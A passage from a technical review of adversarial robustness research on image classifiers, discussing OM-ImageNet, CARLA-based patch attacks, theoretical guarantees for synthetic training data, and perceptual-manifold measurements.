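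1. Choose 69,480 training photographs and 7,200 test photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes.
2. Train StyleGAN, an image-generating network, on the training photographs. Its drawing part g turns a list of numbers w into a picture.
3. For each photograph x, search for the w that makes g(w) as similar to x as possible. The search minimises the sum of the ℓ1 distance, which adds up the absolute pixel differences, and a learned measure of how different two pictures look.
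4. Use the redrawn picture g(w) in place of the photograph, and give it the photograph's label.

Every picture in the dataset is on the generator's manifold by construction, and the textures, lighting and poses vary. Attackers can change the pixels or the numbers in w, as they can with FONTS. The table shows the accuracy of four 50-layer networks. The pixel attack could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, and the latent attack could change each number in w by up to 0.02.

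| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| On pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| On latent attacks | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| On both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

As with FONTS, training on latent attacks improved ordinary accuracy but gave almost no protection against pixel attacks. Training on pixel attacks did protect against them, but slightly lowered ordinary accuracy. These effects evidently do not require plain letters on an empty background.

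The main result from Squiggles does not reappear on the redrawn photographs of OM-ImageNet. The latent attack left an ordinary network with 94.8 percent accuracy on curves but only 0.26 percent on the photographs. However, the attack budgets are not comparable, and the OM-ImageNet network had about a thousandth as many training images as the Squiggles network and misclassified a quarter of the test images before any attack. The OM-ImageNet figures for ordinary training are also identical to those that Xiao and colleagues give for ImageNet in their study of on-manifold attacks, so the two papers are probably not independent evidence.

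The labels could also explain part of the difference. Lin and colleagues keep each photograph's original label, although changing w can alter the object in the picture and the redrawing may already have blurred it. Some answers counted as errors may therefore be correct. Like a shape dataset, OM-ImageNet has a known manifold, but it lacks known true labels for the attacked pictures. To get them, people would have to label a sample of those pictures.

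The dataset does allow a direct test of transfer, because each redrawn picture has an original. Lin and colleagues trained networks on the redrawn pictures and tested them on the original test photographs. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 74.72 percent on the redrawn pictures to 67.21 percent on the originals, but the other networks kept most of their robustness. Under the pixel attack, the network trained on that attack scored 38.88 percent on the redrawn pictures and 37.32 percent on the originals. The network trained on both attacks scored 37.86 and 34.63 percent.

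Large differences between the defences also carried over. When the attacker added fog, training on both kinds of attack beat training on pixel attacks alone by 12 points on the redrawn pictures and 13 on the originals. A smaller difference reversed under an image-filtering attack called Gabor, where training on both was ahead by 1.2 points on the redrawn pictures but behind by 0.8 on the originals. Because a gap this small can reverse between photographs and redrawn copies of them, a similar gap on curves is no basis for choosing a defence for photographs.

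### Simulated streets

In a driving simulator, a program places every object and records what it is, so researchers know more about what each image contains than they would with a learned generator. *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for collecting images from CARLA, a simulator of streets with traffic, pedestrians and weather. The tool records which object each pixel belongs to. A configuration file and a random seed define each scene, so researchers can reproduce it and change one factor, such as the weather or the camera position.

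The attacks in this work are patches, printed patterns that an attacker could stick on a wall or a sign. The program places a plain green patch in the scene, then applies the adversarial pattern to it as a texture. The simulator draws the patch with the same shadows and lighting as everything around it, effects that a pattern pasted onto a finished image would lack.

Liu and colleagues used the tool to examine attacks and defences. In one scene, a patch on a wall confused a network that tracks pedestrians. When they optimised the patch on a single video, it worked poorly on others, but it improved when they used five videos and then ten. They also tested a defence that removes the background of a video, and the patch with it. It worked when the camera was still but largely failed when the camera moved slightly. Another defence, trained on low-resolution images, located the patch in the wrong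 place in a high-resolution image.

These illustrated examples show how a controlled scene can expose a hidden assumption, in this case that the background stays still. Repeating a real street scene while changing only the camera's movement would be slow, expensive and perhaps impossible. The examples don't include measured success rates, so they can't show how often such defences fail.

The simulator also helps in interpreting the results of pixel attacks on shapes. Liu and colleagues consider attacks such as PGD too powerful for judging physical systems, because these attacks alter the image after the camera has captured it. A network that fails under a pixel attack might be safe from an attacker who can only change objects in the scene. But this work does not test class-changing perturbations, because patches on walls do not change what a pedestrian is. Testing such perturbations would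 require objects that change gradually from one class to another under a known rule, as the curves do.

### What theory guarantees

In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) examine when networks trained on synthetic images also work on real ones. They compare a distribution of real images with a distribution of synthetic ones. They assume that there are two classes and that an image's probability of belonging to each class doesn't depend on which distribution it came from.

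Synthetic training provably works if the generator produces every kind of real image often enough. Suppose no kind of image is more than ten times as common in reality as in the synthetic data. A network whose error rate on synthetic images is 0.2 percentage points above the lowest possible will then be at most 2 points above the lowest possible rate on real images. As the synthetic training set grows, the error on real images falls at the same rate as it would with real training data, up to a constant factor.

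The guarantee does not cover real images that the generator never produces. If the available networks are flexible enough, one of them is almost perfect on synthetic images and wrong as often as possible on these real images. No test on synthetic data, however large, can detect this. The problem remains even when the synthetic and real distributions are very close in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the synthetic images would have to move to match the real ones.

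Limits on how fast the network and the true class probabilities can change restore a partial guarantee. Let f(x) be the network's score for an image, positive for one class and negative for the other, and let f*(x) be the true log-odds, which are positive when the first class is more probable. If neither can change faster than L and L* per unit of ℓ2 distance, each synthetic image x that the network classifies correctly has a safe radius

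r(x) = min( |f(x)|/L, |f*(x)|/L* )

For example, with f(x) = 4, L = 2, f*(x) = 3 and L* = 3, the radius is the smaller of 4/2 and 3/3, which is 1. Any image less than 1 away from x has the same most probable class as x, and the network gives it the same answer as x. Only real images outside all these balls can add to the network's error beyond the unavoidable minimum.

Of the main theorems, this last one is the most closely related to adversarial robustness. Its argument also covers an attacked version of x, since a perturbation smaller than r(x) can cause neither a sensitivity error nor an invariance error. The term |f*(x)|/L* is a lower bound on the class-changing distance ε*. But the theorem requires labels that are never completely certain and class probabilities that change gradually. The Squiggles rule violates both conditions, because the label switches as soon as a curve touches itself.

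The other theorems concern the average error on unaltered images. An attacker looks for rare errors, so a low average does not protect a network, even if the generator covers all real images. (The paper uses "adversarial classifier" to mean a network that gives inverted answers on real images, not one that resists attacks or is the target of them.) The theorems also require the task to be the same in both domains. They could apply to a network trained on FONTS letters and used on photographed letters, but not to a comparison between crossing curves and photographs of dogs.

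Odunlami and colleagues took 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, had a language model describe them, and used four modern image generators to produce 32,200 synthetic counterparts. To construct a worst case, they trained networks on correctly labelled synthetic images and real images with inverted labels, which gave error rates of up to 0.5 percent on synthetic images and 99.25 percent on real ones. Ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a network. Across 90 network designs trained only on synthetic images, those that made more errors on synthetic images also tended to make more on real ones, with a squared correlation of up to 0.92, depending on the generator. These errors were on unaltered images, so robustness under attack may not correlate as well.

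### Asking the same question of photographs

Even without a labelling rule, researchers can ask whether an attack changed a photograph's class. In a study of attacked CIFAR-10 images by Bartoldson and colleagues, three raters judged that 727 images no longer showed their labelled class. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated human accuracy on the whole benchmark. On average, the raters correctly classified about 64 percent of the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the network. If they would also have recognised the other 7,371 images, their accuracy on all 10,000 would be 90.46 percent.

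Bartoldson and colleagues separately calculated a similar limit for networks. They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted formulas to predict robustness from these quantities. The predicted robust accuracy levels off near 90 percent, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching the estimated human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

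The two figures agree, which suggests that damaged images account for much of the ceiling, but both are rough. The human estimate uses ratings from only three people and depends on an assumption about images they did not rate. The formulas extrapolate far beyond the networks the researchers trained. The attacks were also designed to fool a network, so the 90 percent figure does not measure how well people would do against attacks designed to fool them.

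Damaged images account for only part of the network's errors on CIFAR-10. When Bartoldson and colleagues excluded them, estimated human accuracy rose to 96.46 percent, but the network's accuracy was still below 80 percent. Most of the network's errors were therefore sensitivity errors, as on Squiggles.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study which images a network assigns to a class, rather than which attacked photographs have changed class. They call the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90 percent confidence its perceptual manifold for that class. To sample the manifold for "cat", they start from random coloured noise and follow the gradient that raises the network's confidence in "cat" until it passes 90 percent. The resulting images still look like noise to a person.

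They then measured in how many directions these images vary, using the participation ratio

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … )

where each λ is the variance along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If the variance is equal in three directions and zero in the rest, d is 3. If one direction has a variance of 1 and two others have 0.1, d is 1.44/1.02, or about 1.4, because most of the variation is in a single direction.

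| Images | Available dimensions | Natural images of a class | Images the network accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | 3,072 | About 10 | About 3,060 |
| ImageNet, ordinary network | 150,528 | About 20 | Over 130,000 |
| Photographs of scenes, CLIP | 150,528 | About 20 | Over 135,000 |

CLIP is a network that scores how well an image matches a sentence. Photographs typically score about 0.3 for a simple description, but Salvatore and colleagues turned noise into images that scored 0.6. They found that the set of such images was as large for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

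They explain noise-like attacks by saying that the set of images a network accepts as a given class reaches into almost every part of image space. A photograph of a dog is then close to some image that the network accepts as a cat, and the smallest change that reaches it need not make the dog look more like a cat. This agrees with the off-manifold explanation of the Squiggles results.

The dimension figures alone don't prove the explanation, because a set can vary in many directions without filling the space. Three perpendicular line segments of equal length that cross at their midpoints have a participation ratio of 3, although each is only a line. Starting the search from random noise also tends to raise the ratio, because the accepted images inherit most of that noise. And the comparison is between everything a network accepts as a cat and a set of photographs, which includes only some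 of the images a person would accept as a cat.

Salvatore and colleagues support the link to attacks with a simplified model in which the accepted set is an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from low to the full dimension of CIFAR-10 image space, its squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to 50. The final distance is therefore about 7, while the usual budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of at most 1.74. The model shows the direction of the effect but does not account for attacks as small as real ones.

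Better evidence comes from their comparison of 18 networks, in which those with lower-dimensional accepted sets tended to be more robust. The correlation does not show whether lower dimensionality causes robustness or the reverse. They also report that even the most robust networks accept far more images than people do, and describe networks in March 2026 as nowhere near as robust as human vision.

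A shape dataset could test the idea more strictly. Squiggles networks must classify even pure noise as "self-intersecting" or "non-intersecting", so researchers would first have to add a class for pictures without a curve. They could then measure how much noise the network classifies as a curve, and whether training that reduces this amount also makes attacks harder.

### Claims that shapes can support

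Experiments on shape datasets can disprove a general claim, because one clear counterexample is enough, and they can show that a mechanism is possible. Claims about other images need to be tested on those images.

| Claim | Can a shape dataset support it? | Example, or the extra test needed |
|---|---|---|
| A general statement is false, such as "an accurate network resists small changes" | Yes, with one counterexample | The Squiggles network was 98.75% accurate, but 12.86% under a faint pixel attack |
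| A mechanism is possible, such as noise training that moves attacks onto the shape | Yes | On Squiggles, the checkerboard pattern disappeared after noise training |
| A measurement method works, such as an attack that finds known weaknesses | Yes, if researchers know the right answer in advance | Check whether PGD finds a filled gap of known size that fools the network |
| The same mechanism causes most errors on photographs | No | Change the suspected cause in networks for photographs and measure whether attacks become harder |
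| A network will reach a certain robust accuracy in another domain | No | Attack it on images from that domain and have people label a sample of the results |
| One defence is better than another for photographs | No | Repeat the comparison on photographs, and distrust small differences |
| A defence scales to larger images | No | Test several resolutions with budgets scaled for each, then photographs, including some with fog and low contrast |
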